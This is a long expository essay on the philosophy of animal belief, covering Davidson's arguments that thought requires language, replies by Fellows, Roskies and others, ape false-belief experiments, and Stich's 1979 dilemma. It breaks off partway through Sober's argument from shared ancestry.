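# Do animals have beliefs? Stich's 1979 argument and the problem of saying what a creature without language believes

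## Belief, content and the problem of creatures without language

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether animals without language have beliefs, and about whether anyone could say what those beliefs are. The usual example is a dog that watches its owner bury a bone in the yard and later digs at that spot. Most people would say the dog digs there because it believes a bone is buried there and wants to get it. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stephen Stich built a dilemma on a case like this one.

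"Belief" here means something more ordinary than faith or considered opinion. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case, as people do when they believe that they have a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. They need not be thinking about it at the time. So crediting a dog with a belief about a bone doesn't require supposing that the dog is thinking about the bone.

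Someone who says "the dog believes that a bone is buried there" makes two claims. The first is that the dog is in a state that works the way beliefs work. The second is that this state has a particular content, namely that a *bone* is *buried* there and not, for instance, that something tasty is under the loose soil. The digging is decent evidence that the dog takes something to be so, but much weaker evidence for "bone" over "something tasty", since a dog would dig either way.

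### Belief as a cause of action

Beliefs explain behaviour only together with desires. A dog that believes a bone is buried by the fence may stay on its mat if it has just eaten, and a hungry dog with no belief about the bone has no reason to dig by the fence in particular. Similarly, someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe it will keep the water off and would rather stay dry. This is an old difficulty for anyone who hopes to define a belief by the behaviour it produces. The same belief leads to different behaviour when the surrounding beliefs and desires change, so the definition has to mention other mental states.

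Most philosophers now take the "because" in "the dog digs because it believes a bone is there" to be causal. *Reasons, actions, and the will* describes a time when many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and gives Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons and Causes" most of the credit for overturning that consensus. Davidson later became the best-known opponent of animal belief, so the causal view of reasons does not settle whether the dog has beliefs. Jonathan Bennett, in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, applied the point to animals. On his view, the concept of desire is essentially explanatory, and people who attribute beliefs and desires to animals are trying to explain what the animals do.

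The dog's belief about where the bone is explains its digging, not the bone's actual location. If the owner had secretly moved the bone, the dog would presumably still dig in the old place. Human experiments separate belief from fact more sharply. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe placebo studies in which researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. In one such study, from 2015, believing they were getting nicotine affected smokers' cravings, and a form of learning from reward, more than actually getting it did.

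Philosophers call the pattern of causes and effects that makes a state the kind of state it is its functional role. A hard drive is a good non-mental comparison. It can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as a computer can put it into states that later yield the right outputs. Functionalists hold that mental states are like this too, and that a belief is whatever state plays the belief role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal links that philosophers have often taken to be part of that role:

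1. Someone who believes Q, believes that if Q then P, and reflects on the two, typically comes to believe P.
2. Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light typically comes to believe that the shirt is red.
3. Someone who believes that doing A would bring about E, and who wants E, typically forms an intention to do A, unless a contrary desire wins out.
4. Someone who believes P typically asserts P, when conditions favour sincerity.

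The digging dog seems to fit the links from perception and to action fairly well. It is harder to tell by watching animals whether they draw inferences. A dog can't assert anything, but the four links are typical of belief rather than necessary for it, so this doesn't rule out a dog's having beliefs by definition. Brian Loar, one of the few functionalists to describe the role in any detail, emphasized perception and action. The idea of a functional role therefore doesn't make language a condition of belief, and a philosopher who wants that condition has to argue for it.

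### What comes after "that"

Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at something that can be true or false. Reports of such states typically contain a subject, an attitude, and a sentence after the word "that". Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life; somebody else may doubt it or fear it. These are different attitudes to the same proposition. The content of a belief is the proposition believed, and the sentence a speaker uses to state it ("a bone is buried there") is the content sentence.

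A content sentence belongs to the language of the person making the report, which need not be the believer's language. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, gives the example of a mouse, whose fear of a cat we may treat as a relation between the mouse and an English sentence. He calls this "unnatural without being therefore wrong", and compares it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise, which is accurate even though there were no clocks at the time. An English sentence can therefore describe a creature without language. A particular sentence may still describe it incorrectly, and Quine's work on belief reports among humans shows how this can happen.

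Suppose that Tom has read about the Roman orator Cicero, who denounced the conspirator Catiline. Tom has never heard that English writers used to call the same man Tully. Now compare two reports:

- Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline.
- Tom believes that Tully denounced Catiline.

The first is true, but the second seems false, although the only change is that it uses another name for the same man. Outside belief reports, such a swap doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. If Cicero denounced Catiline, then Tully did, whatever Tom thinks. Philosophers call a report opaque, or *de dicto*, when swapping names in this way can turn a truth into a falsehood.

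We can also report Tom's belief in a way that stays true when we swap the names, by saying that Tom believes, *of* Cicero, that he denounced Catiline. This is equally true of Tully, since he is the same man. A report that permits the swap is called transparent, or *de re*. On Quine's account, an opaque report relates two things, Tom and a proposition, while a transparent report relates three, Tom, Cicero and the attribute of having denounced Catiline. Because the transparent report relates Tom to the man himself, it makes no difference what we call him. But we can change only the name outside the "that" clause, and the wording of what Tom believes about the man stays fixed.

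According to Gottlob Frege, the swap fails in the opaque case because a belief report has to indicate how the believer represents the thing. "Cicero" matches a way in which Tom thinks of the man, but "Tully" does not. *Propositional Attitude Reports*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Frege's answer using Superman and Clark Kent instead of Cicero. Frege's theory has its critics, and philosophers have disputed almost every detail of the opaque/transparent distinction since the 1980s, but hardly anyone denies that the difference between the two cases needs explaining.

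A transparent report of the dog's belief is easy to give. If the bone is the thing the owner bought on Tuesday, then the dog believes, of the thing the owner bought on Tuesday, that it is buried in the yard. This can be true even though the dog knows nothing about Tuesdays or buying. An opaque report is harder to give because it is supposed to capture how the dog itself thinks of what it is digging for. We can test an opaque report of Tom's belief by asking him. Saul Kripke made the assumption behind this test explicit. If a person sincerely and competently accepts a sentence, they believe what it expresses, and a companion principle adds that if they withhold acceptance, they do not believe it. Neither principle applies to a dog, which neither accepts nor rejects sentences. An opaque report of a dog's belief therefore has to be based on the dog's other behaviour, and much of the dispute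 about animal belief is over whether behaviour can ever be enough.

### Concepts and the company beliefs keep

To believe that a bone is buried there, it seems, a creature must be able to think of something as a bone. Philosophers call this kind of ability a concept, and they disagree about how much it takes to have one. If reliable sorting is enough, a dog that picks out bones from among sticks and stones has a concept of a bone. If it must also know something about what bones are, such as that they come from inside animals, the dog probably has no such concept, or at least has one rather unlike its owner's.

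The demanding view draws support from holism about content, the view that what a belief is about depends on the believer's many other beliefs. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on belief, Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but only Ani believes that whales are fish. An atomist says that they share exactly the same belief about salmon, since the belief about whales is a separate matter. A holist says that their beliefs about salmon differ slightly, because they disagree over what a fish is.

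Suppose Ani's beliefs about fish gradually grow stranger, until she holds that an animal is a "fish" simply because Martians visit it regularly, and that they visit leopards and banana slugs as well as salmon and whales. By then she plainly does not believe what Sanjay believes, though both still say "salmon are fish". Yet no single step looks like the point at which they stopped agreeing, so the holist concludes that sameness of belief was a matter of degree from the start. If that is right, it is hard to say that a dog shares our beliefs about bones, because its other beliefs about bones must differ from ours far more than Ani's view of whales differs from Sanjay's.

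Holism also raises a problem about human beliefs. Shakespeare and a modern physician seem to share the belief that blood is red, though almost everything else they believe about blood is different. A holist could reply by specifying which differences in surrounding belief matter a lot and which matter little, but the entry reports no influential attempt to do so. According to *Animal Minds*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics go further and take radical holism to imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same things, which they treat as a refutation. An argument from holism against animal belief therefore needs a version strong enough to rule out the dog's beliefs but weak enough to let Shakespeare and the physician share one, and that version is not easy to formulate.

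### What kind of thing a belief is

Three views of the nature of belief recur in the debate. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content stored in the mind, where it plays the role of a belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and in many versions also to think and feel, as if it were true. Interpretationists hold that a creature has a belief when an observer can make good sense of its pattern of behaviour by attributing that belief.

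The difference between these views shows in the case of Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves just like his neighbours. Nobody knows what is inside his head. A dispositionalist or interpretationist can grant, without knowing this, that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist has to allow that he might not believe it if he turns out to have the wrong internal structure.

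Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, judges representationalism to be probably the dominant view, though he favours dispositionalism. Neither of these views, nor interpretationism, by itself rules out belief in dogs. A dog could have inner representations without speaking a public language, and it can certainly have dispositions to act as if there were food behind a screen. Mandelbaum and Ballarini conclude that most current theories are compatible with belief in creatures without language. But much depends on the details of each theory, and the two most prominent interpretationists disagreed about whether belief requires language. Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational believer, accepted that a good enough chess computer would have beliefs. Davidson required behaviour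 that an interpreter could read as speech. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, hold that the debate has continued mainly because people disagree about the nature of belief, which would explain why better data about dogs have not ended it.

### Three questions to keep apart

People can easily confuse the question of whether animals have beliefs with the questions of whether we can say what they believe and whether animals know that others have beliefs. Evidence that bears on one of these questions may be irrelevant to another.

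Whether a creature has beliefs depends on what states it is in and how they work. Saying what it believes also depends on us, and on whether our language has a content sentence that fits. Among humans, it at least seems possible for someone to have beliefs that we cannot report. A traveller who meets someone whose language she does not know has no doubt that the stranger believes many things, but she may be unable to say what most of them are. She could solve this by learning the language. A dog has no language to learn, and one of the main disputes is whether anything else could take its place.

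Knowing that *others* have beliefs is a further ability, part of what psychologists call theory of mind. Chimpanzees, for example, take account of what a rival can see when deciding whether to go for food. *Animal Cognition* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a long debate over whether they are reasoning about what the rival sees or only about which way its body is facing. If they are reasoning only about the body, that would be evidence against their ability to read minds, but not against their having beliefs of their own about where the food is. Similarly, many developmental psychologists have held that children do not understand that a belief can be false until they are at least three, but few people would infer that two-year-olds have no beliefs.

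Whether a creature with beliefs is also conscious is a further question, and theories of consciousness imply conflicting answers for animals.

Davidson did not accept that these questions are independent. He argued that a creature needs the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and needs language to have that concept. If he was right, an animal that has no idea that beliefs can be true or false has no beliefs, even if it behaves skillfully.

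## Malcolm's dog and Davidson's case that thought needs language, 1972 to 1982

Norman Malcolm's "Thoughtless Brutes", an address to the American Philosophical Association from 1972–73, introduced an example that later writers on this question often returned to. A dog is chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs at full speed towards an oak tree, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple instead. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into its branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm held that they could well be right, and that they would have the right kind of evidence for the claim.

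Malcolm was answering Descartes, who took animals' lack of speech as a sign that they do not think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes seems to have meant by "thought" the kind that comes to someone at a particular moment. A person has a thought of this kind when it suddenly occurs to them that the back door is unlocked. But someone can also think all afternoon that the shops close at six without it once crossing their mind. Malcolm granted that the dog cannot have the thought that the cat went up the oak, but he denied that this is any reason to doubt that the dog *thinks* it did.

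Österman, in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, explains that for Malcolm, having a thought implies framing a proposition, and we wouldn't naturally say that a dog barking under a tree is doing that. Österman also quotes a later essay in which Malcolm went further. A cat is watching a mouse hole, and we say it believes that a mouse may come out. "This is just doing," Malcolm wrote. On this view, the cat's belief is just its behaving this way in these circumstances. That makes the belief easy to establish, but if the belief is the watching, it can't cause the cat to watch, and most philosophers now think that beliefs cause actions.

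In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), Donald Davidson argued that Malcolm had drawn the line in the wrong place. As Davidson understood him, Malcolm held that a creature thinks that something is so if it is aware that it is so, but has the thought only if it is also aware of being aware. On this view, language separates creatures that merely think from creatures that have the concept of a thought. Davidson replied that nothing can think without the concept of a thought, so even the dog's simple belief about the cat would require language.

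Davidson used "having a language" mainly to mean being able to interpret what others say. He claimed that a creature that can't interpret any speech has no thoughts at all. He did not hold that thinking is silent speech, and he allowed that speakers may have thoughts for which there are no words. He recalls lecturing on this at least ten times, from Valdosta, Georgia, to Auckland, under the title "Why Animals Can't Think", which he admits was tendentious.

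Davidson accepted that we explain and sometimes predict what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and that we often have no better way of doing it. But he argued that such an explanation can be justified and still be wrong. Someone who has no idea how a heat-seeking missile works might do best by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by turning as it does. Davidson had a better explanation because he knew that people who wanted to destroy aeroplanes had built the missile to turn that way. He granted that dogs behave far more like people than missiles do, so he needed to find something that belief requires and dogs lack.

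### The oak and the oldest tree in sight

The oak in Malcolm's story, Davidson supposes, is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Or that it went up the same tree as last time? Davidson found such questions hard even to understand. His example in 1975 was a dog that knows its master is home. The master is Mr Smith, who is also president of the bank, and Davidson saw no way to decide whether the dog knows that Mr Smith is home or that the bank president is. His argument from opacity goes roughly like this:

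1. Reports of belief are opaque.
2. To justify an opaque report, we need evidence that the believer thinks of the thing under one description and not under another that also fits it.
3. Only behaviour that we can interpret as speech provides such evidence.
4. So we cannot justify an opaque report about a creature without speech.

The problem also arises with people when they say nothing. Someone who chooses an apple over a pear may prefer apples to pears, red things to yellow things, or whatever is on the left. Swapping the fruit's positions would test the last explanation. Davidson accepted that repeated tests make some explanations more plausible than others, but he thought we would still have to guess when the chooser regards two options as the same.

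Speech is probably not the only thing that can show which description a creature has in mind. Roger Fellows, who agrees with Davidson that animals have no beliefs, gives a good counterexample in *Animal Belief*. He imagines coming home to a dark house, where his dog Fido rushes at him growling. When he turns on the light, the growls turn to whimpers, perhaps of joy. Fellows says the most natural description is that Fido did not realise that the man in the dark was his master. This report is opaque. The man in the dark and the master are the same person, but the dog treats him differently depending on how it recognises him. Fellows uses the case against Descartes, but it also counts against Davidson's third premise.

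Some of Davidson's questions also have easy answers. Nothing a dog does depends on what a bank is, so we have good reason to deny that it thinks of its master as a bank president. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general version of this reply from David Armstrong, José Bermúdez and others: we can study what an animal can tell apart, then stipulate that our words mean no more than this when we report its beliefs. It would be harder to determine whether a dog thinks of something as a "tree" or as a "tall thing that cats climb", but this kind of distinction is also harder to draw with small children.

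At most, the argument shows that we can't justify saying *what* the dog believes. John Searle and Colin McGinn took Davidson to be inferring from this that the dog believes nothing, and objected that failing to prove what a creature thinks does not prove that it isn't thinking. Davidson said he did not rely on that inference. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, adds that belief and language could both be opaque even if language is not the only source of opacity. Jerry Fodor, for example, holds that thinking uses an inner language, which a creature could have without understanding anyone's speech.

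### What a dog would have to know about trees

Someone who wants to defend the dog can fall back on a transparent report: the dog believes, of that oak, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of the oak in some way or other. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, then it presumably needs some general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, that they need soil and water, that they have leaves or needles, and that they burn. Davidson insisted that there is no fixed list. But with no such beliefs at all, he thought, there would be no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about a tree. This gives him an argument from holism:

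1. A belief is about trees only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, most of them true.
2. Without speech, we could never have adequate grounds for crediting a creature with those other beliefs.
3. So we never have adequate grounds for saying that a creature without speech has a belief about a tree, even in a transparent report.

Davidson applied the requirement of truth strictly, asking whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. Our earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a very large, hot star. If someone believes none of this, he wrote, it is not certain that they are thinking about the earth at all. (Stich also appeals to background beliefs, but he requires them to resemble our own rather than to be true.) Most people would say that the ancients were thinking about the earth and were wrong about its shape, so the example makes the first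 premise look too strong.

George Graham objected that a dog can have a network of beliefs about trees, built from its own concepts, without any beliefs about soil or needles. He gave the example of a musicologist and a lay person who both believe that Horowitz was a better classical pianist than Rubinstein, although the musicologist has many concepts that the lay person lacks. Fellows replied that Graham begs the question about the dog, and that the two people must have a great many beliefs in common to recognise that they agree. But the second point concerns what people need to recognise a shared belief, and a dog could have a belief about a tree without recognising that anyone shares it.

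The claim that we could never have grounds for crediting a dog with general beliefs is also hard to accept. Davidson's own examples of the required beliefs include the belief that cats can climb trees. If a dog regularly looks up into trees after losing a cat, but never up lamp posts, that is some evidence that it believes something like this. The behavior is no evidence that the dog believes trees need soil and water, but Davidson offered no fixed list of required beliefs, so he can't insist on that one.

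Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, thinks that opacity and holism show something about how far thought depends on language, but that neither stops animals from having simple thoughts. Our reports of those thoughts fit awkwardly because the words we use have connections that go well beyond anything in the animal's behaviour. This seems about right, though it leaves open what makes a thought simple. Fellows cites Bernard Williams's point that anyone who credits animals with only simple concepts should be able to say how to measure a concept's complexity, which is no easier than measuring the simplicity of a scientific theory.

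Davidson took opacity and holism to show only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language. To argue that there can't be any, he turned to the concept of belief.

### The missing coin

The argument on which Davidson relied most has two premises:

1. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
2. A creature that has the concept of belief must be able to interpret the speech of others.
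3. So a creature that has beliefs must be able to interpret the speech of others.

For Davidson, having the concept of belief means understanding that a belief may be true or false, and so that things may differ from how one takes them to be. This requires people to have some beliefs about beliefs, but not to reflect on everything they believe.

In 1975 Davidson gave almost no argument for the first premise beyond restating it: "Someone cannot have a belief unless he understands the possibility of being mistaken." In 1982 he added an argument from surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and am surprised to find no coin. According to Davidson, surprise requires me to notice the contrast between what I believed before and what I believe now, not just to change my belief. Noticing the contrast means believing that my earlier belief was false. He thought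 nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises, and concluded that nobody could have one without the concept of belief.

Davidson tested this idea on Arthur, a creature without language invented by Donald Weiss. Arthur is a sort of super-dog from another planet who lives alone on Earth while people watch him through a one-way mirror. One day he finds a shiny metal, heats it in his fire and tries to hammer it into shape, as he has done with other metals. It won't bend, even when he tries again more slowly. He paces, sits down and stares for fifteen minutes. Then he jumps up, piles wood on the fire, buries the metal in it and hammers again, this time successfully. Weiss thought that anyone watching would credit Arthur with reflective intelligence. Davidson objected that Weiss's description assumed too much, but agreed that Weiss was looking for the right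 kind of evidence. Davidson said that if Arthur really is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs.

His concession is striking because surprise can show in behaviour. Roskies points to experiments that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Five-month-old infants watched an experimenter put one toy behind a screen and then a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies concludes that more than a year before they can talk, infants notice when what they see doesn't match what they expect, and that surprise therefore doesn't need language.

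Davidson could answer that looking longer is not surprise in his sense, because the infant may register that a toy is missing without believing that it *had believed* there were two. Peter Carruthers in effect accepts this description but concludes that surprise does not require a belief about one's own beliefs. On his account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, surprise needs only a mechanism that is sensitive to conflicts between contents, such as "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket". The mechanism responds by widening the eyes, raising alertness and directing attention to the pocket, and being surprised is being aware of these changes. The mechanism needs access to what one believes, but not the information that one believes it.

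Carruthers's account seems good enough to block the argument. Davidson needs every believer to be capable of the reflective kind of surprise, and the coin example shows only that adult humans are. He can define surprise so that it always involves a belief about a belief, but then he has no independent reason to think that a dog with beliefs would be surprised rather than merely startled into looking again. Fellows raises much the same difficulty before trying to solve it. He asks why a creature must monitor its own beliefs if changes in the world can cancel or modify them without any reflection. Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of the dog in Malcolm's story, which can notice that the cat isn't up that tree after all and change its belief.

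### From speech to the concept of belief, and back

The argument for the second premise begins with what it takes to understand a speaker. Suppose that Smith, standing in the rain, accepts as true a sentence in a language you don't know. He accepts it partly because of what he takes it to mean and partly because of what he believes about the weather, and you can't observe either directly. Davidson's solution is to assume that Smith's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly right, and work out what his sentences mean by matching them to the circumstances in which he accepts them. But Smith will sometimes be mistaken, and if you never allowed for this, you would get his meanings wrong. So you need to distinguish between a sentence being true and Smith thinking it is true. According to Davidson, the concept of belief exists to account for this difference, and we can understand that concept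 only through its role in interpreting speech.

John Bishop objected in 1980, as Fellows reports, that this supports the wrong conditional. It may well show that anyone who interprets speech has the concept of belief, but Davidson needs the converse, that anyone who has the concept of belief interprets speech. Davidson asserts this when he writes that we get the idea of belief only from interpretation, but his account of how interpretation works gives no reason for the "only". A creature might need to allow for error when predicting where a rival will search for food, and this would involve no sentences.

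"Rational Animals" partly answers this objection with an analogy to surveying. If I were fixed to one spot on the earth, I could tell what direction things lay in but not how far away they were. Because I can move, I can take a sighting from a second position and work out the distance by triangulation. Davidson suggests that our sense of an objective world also depends on a triangle. Two creatures each respond to the same object, and communication between them forms the base of the triangle. Each can then compare its view of the object with the other's, and so arrive at the idea that the object is the way it is regardless of what either of them thinks. Davidson says he can't think of another way to reach the idea of objective truth, but he admits that he doesn't know how to show that there isn't one.

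The triangle may not need speech either. Robert Lurz argues that opacity and holism show, at most, that we lack justification for attributing beliefs to animals, not that we can't attribute them, since people do so all the time. If we can use a speechless creature's behavior to attribute beliefs to it, perhaps another speechless creature can too, and two of them could form a triangle without speech. Roskies makes the related point that joint action seems as good a basis for the triangle as conversation. She adds that I could not compare views with someone unless I already took that person to be part of a world outside my own mind. If so, the idea of such a world can't come from the comparison.

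Davidson seems to have believed that only creatures with language can think, and to have known that he had not proved it. He says more than once that his reasoning falls short of proof, and such admissions have led to a milder reading of him. Couto argues that he never meant to deny that animals think, and claimed only that we could never confirm it. But Davidson states his thesis flatly in both papers, and in a footnote to "Rational Animals" he says that he holds it there, as in his lectures.

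### Fellows's repair

Fellows accepts Bishop's objection and finds Davidson's brief defence of the first premise unconvincing, but he thinks both premises are true and tries to support them better.

Davidson argues that a creature needs language to have the concept of belief. Anyone who has the concept knows that beliefs are supposed to be true, and so knows the difference between true and false. To know this difference, a creature must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. If a bone seems to be gone, for example, either someone has taken it or it was never there. A creature that could not tell these possibilities apart would have no idea of an objective world. Language lets us tell them apart because the sentences that state what we believe keep fairly stable meanings while we compare them with the world and with what other people believe.

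The last step has the same weakness as Davidson's triangle. Fellows explains how language could help a creature tell the two kinds of change apart, but not why only language could. Memory is an obvious alternative. A dog that remembers seeing the bone and a dog that only smelled something like a bone are in different positions when they find nothing there.

Fellows's argument that belief requires the concept of belief is more original. To believe that something is a bone, a creature must have the concept of a bone, and Fellows holds that having any concept involves some grasp of what might have been. If everything red happened to be round, and everything round happened to be red, the words "red" and "round" would apply to exactly the same things. They would still express different concepts, because something *could* be red without being round. So a creature with the concept of a bone must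 know which merely possible objects would count as bones, and this takes counterfactual thinking. Fellows takes his account of such thinking from Frank Ramsey. To judge whether B would be the case if A were, you add A to your beliefs, make the smallest changes needed to keep them consistent, and check whether B follows. Because logicians define consistency in terms of truth, Fellows concludes that a creature that thinks in this way has the concept of truth, and therefore the concept of belief.

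The trouble is the move from keeping beliefs consistent to having the *concept* of consistency. People dropped one of two conflicting beliefs long before any logician defined conflict. A creature could adjust its beliefs to keep them consistent without ever thinking about consistency or truth. Fellows himself objects to Davidson that beliefs may change without their owner reflecting on them, and the objection applies equally well to Fellows's own repair. One could also doubt that a dog needs to master the whole range of possible bones to take something to be a bone, even if it would need to do so to share *our* concept of one.

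Fellows published a version of the argument in the journal *Philosophy* as *Animal Belief* (2000), where he added that denying beliefs to animals has no moral implications. Davidson likewise saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thought or language. David Beisecker replied in the same journal with *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002). He concluded that the new arguments did not fix the problems with the old ones, and he doubted the whole strategy of giving the concept of belief special importance. His doubt seems justified, because neither Davidson nor Fellows gives a convincing reason why a creature must think about beliefs to have them.

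### Whether apes attribute beliefs

Roskies uses evidence from children to argue against both of Davidson's premises. Suppose that having the concept of belief means being able to pass a false-belief test, in which a child has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Children too young to pass the classic tests already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they seem to have beliefs without having the concept of belief. Some researchers report that fifteen-month-old infants pass tests that rely less on language. If they are right, children have the concept before they have much language. Either way, one of Davidson's premises is false. He could reply that he meant something less demanding by the concept, and Roskies agrees that he probably did. But if having the concept requires only, say, grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be, it is harder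 to maintain that only speakers could have it.

Apes are a better test than infants, since they don't ordinarily go on to learn a language. When Roskies wrote, in 2015, the evidence suggested that chimpanzees and some monkeys keep track of what others want and of what they have or haven't seen, but not of what they wrongly believe. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), by Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, reported evidence that apes track false beliefs too. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films while their eye movements were recorded. In one film a man sees a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The figure leaves the scene while the man is away, and the man then comes back to search. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the figure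 was. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. In a second experiment the man was looking for a stone in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where he wrongly believed it was, a result that chance would produce only about one time in sixty.

The apes could not just have been looking at the place where the object was, because by then it was in neither place. But they might have expected a person to search for an object wherever that person last saw it, without having any idea of what people believe. Partly for reasons like this, some scientists and philosophers still hold that other primates attribute knowledge but not belief. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026), a rebuttal in the journal *Mind & Language*, re-examines the evidence behind that view and finds that it fits better with apes and monkeys attributing beliefs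 than with their not doing so. It also questions whether attributing beliefs would be as demanding for an animal as others have supposed. It recommends "cautious optimism" and calls for more research.

If apes do understand that others can be mistaken, then a creature can have the concept of belief without interpreting speech, and Davidson's second premise is false. This wouldn't show that Malcolm's dog has beliefs. The dog may well lack the concept of belief, and the ape experiments don't test Davidson's first premise, that a creature needs this concept to have beliefs.

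Davidson, who died in 2003, would probably have resisted even the conclusion about apes. In "Rational Animals" he allowed that a creature without any thoughts could tell colours and shapes apart, learn skills, change its behaviour to stay alive and respond to new things as it had to old ones. He might have said that an ape's glance at a haystack requires no thoughts either. But he also agreed that Arthur, who never says a word, would have beliefs if he were surprised. If wordless behaviour could ever show that Arthur was surprised, it is hard to see why it could never show that an ape expects a man to make a mistake.

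## The two halves of Stich's 1979 dilemma

Davidson tried to show that a creature without language has no beliefs, whereas Stich argued both sides of the question. Stich observed that some philosophers find it obvious that animals have beliefs, and others find it obvious that they don't. He thought that both groups were wrong, and that more facts about animals would not settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether the concept of belief applies to creatures whose abilities are not much in doubt. So he set out the best case he could find for each answer, and concluded that our ordinary concept of belief leaves the question open.

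### The dog at the door

The case for animal beliefs starts from the way people ordinarily explain what someone does, which Stich treats as a rough theory of behaviour. The theory identifies beliefs and desires only by their functional roles, so a dog could have beliefs even if its brain differed from a person's.

An animal that has gone without food, water or sex comes to want it, and generally wants it more the longer it goes without. Pain produces a strong desire to escape. Other desires come from combining a desire with a belief, as when a hungry dog believes that there is a meaty bone in the next room and so comes to want to go there. Beliefs come mainly from perception and inference, and perception can also remove them. Stich illustrates all this with several small examples about a dog, which fit together into one episode:

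1. Fido has not eaten for a while, so he wants food.
2. He watches his master put a meaty bone in the next room. He has a clear view and is paying attention, so he comes to believe that the bone is there.
3. Because he wants food and believes that the bone is in the next room, he comes to want to go into that room.
4. The door is shut. Fido believes that if he scratches at it his master will open it, and that if it opens he will be able to reach the bone. He infers that if he scratches, he will be able to reach the bone.
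5. He therefore wants to scratch at the door, and so wants to move his paw in a certain way.
6. He has no conflicting desire, so his paw moves.

If the door opens and the bone has gone, what Fido sees will remove his belief that it is there.

The theory allows for failure at most of these points. Fido might believe that he would get a severe shock in the next room, and so not want to go in. He might be a rather stupid dog, or he might forget the bone. Like people, he will miss some inferences that logic permits and draw some that it doesn't. Some mechanism must also turn what happens at Fido's eyes into a belief, and another must turn his desire to move a paw into movement, but the common-sense theory doesn't explain how either works.

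On this view, a creature has beliefs if the best psychological explanation of its behaviour is mostly an elaboration of this sketch. Stich accepts that whether animals have beliefs is therefore an empirical question, and that the sketch could turn out to be wrong.

### From people to dogs

In Stich's human example, a man knows that there is beer in the refrigerator because he watched his wife put it there. Later that day, as he snacks on salty crisps, he remarks that he would like a beer and goes to fetch one. It is very hard to imagine an explanation of this that doesn't mention what he wanted and where he believed the beer was. Stich points out that we need only leave out the remark and allow for canine tastes and abilities to get an equally ordinary story about a dog. It might see its owner put a bone in a cupboard, for instance, and paw at the cupboard when it gets hungry. This gives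 the parity argument:

1. A belief-desire theory gives roughly the right explanation of human behaviour.
2. Higher animals often behave much as humans do, and they share ancestors with us.
3. When creatures are alike in these ways, a theory that explains the behaviour of one should, with some adjustment, explain the behaviour of the other.
4. So a belief-desire theory gives roughly the right explanation of the behaviour of higher animals.
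5. A creature has beliefs if such a theory roughly explains its behaviour.
6. So higher animals have beliefs.

Stich considers two ways in which psychologists might do without beliefs. He thinks it just barely possible that behaviourists could explain what animals do without appealing to mental states like these. He finds it less far-fetched that someone might construct an information-processing theory in which we couldn't comfortably identify any part as a store of beliefs or desires. In such a theory, what Fido has learned about the bone might be spread over dozens of separate routines for sniffing, walking and scratching, so that no single state amounted to believing that the bone is in the next room.

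If that theory were true of dogs, dogs would have no beliefs. But Stich thinks it would be remarkable if we could not adapt it to humans, and if the adapted theory were true, the man at the refrigerator would have no beliefs either. An information-processing theory of this kind therefore threatens belief in general. To show that people have beliefs and dogs don't, a critic needs to find a relevant difference between them.

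### What shared descent supports

David Hume argued in 1739 that animals behave so much like us that similar mental processes must be responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that similar behaviour can have very different causes, since even a toy robotic dog behaves in some ways as we do. Stich's appeal to evolution helps answer this objection, because we share ancestors with other animals but not with toy dogs.

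Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, examined how much shared ancestry helps. Suppose that humans behave in a certain way because they have mental state M, and that dogs behave the same way, but that another mechanism, A, could also produce the behaviour. If an early ancestor of both did not behave this way, M could have evolved once, before the two lineages separated, and both could have inherited it. If dogs have A instead, at least two evolutionary changes must have occurred. Biologists generally prefer the history with fewer changes.

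Sober argues that this preference reflects a difference in probability. He assumes that a descendant is likelier to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that no outcome is certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently after they split. It follows that

Pr(humans have M | dogs have M) > Pr(humans have M | dogs have A).

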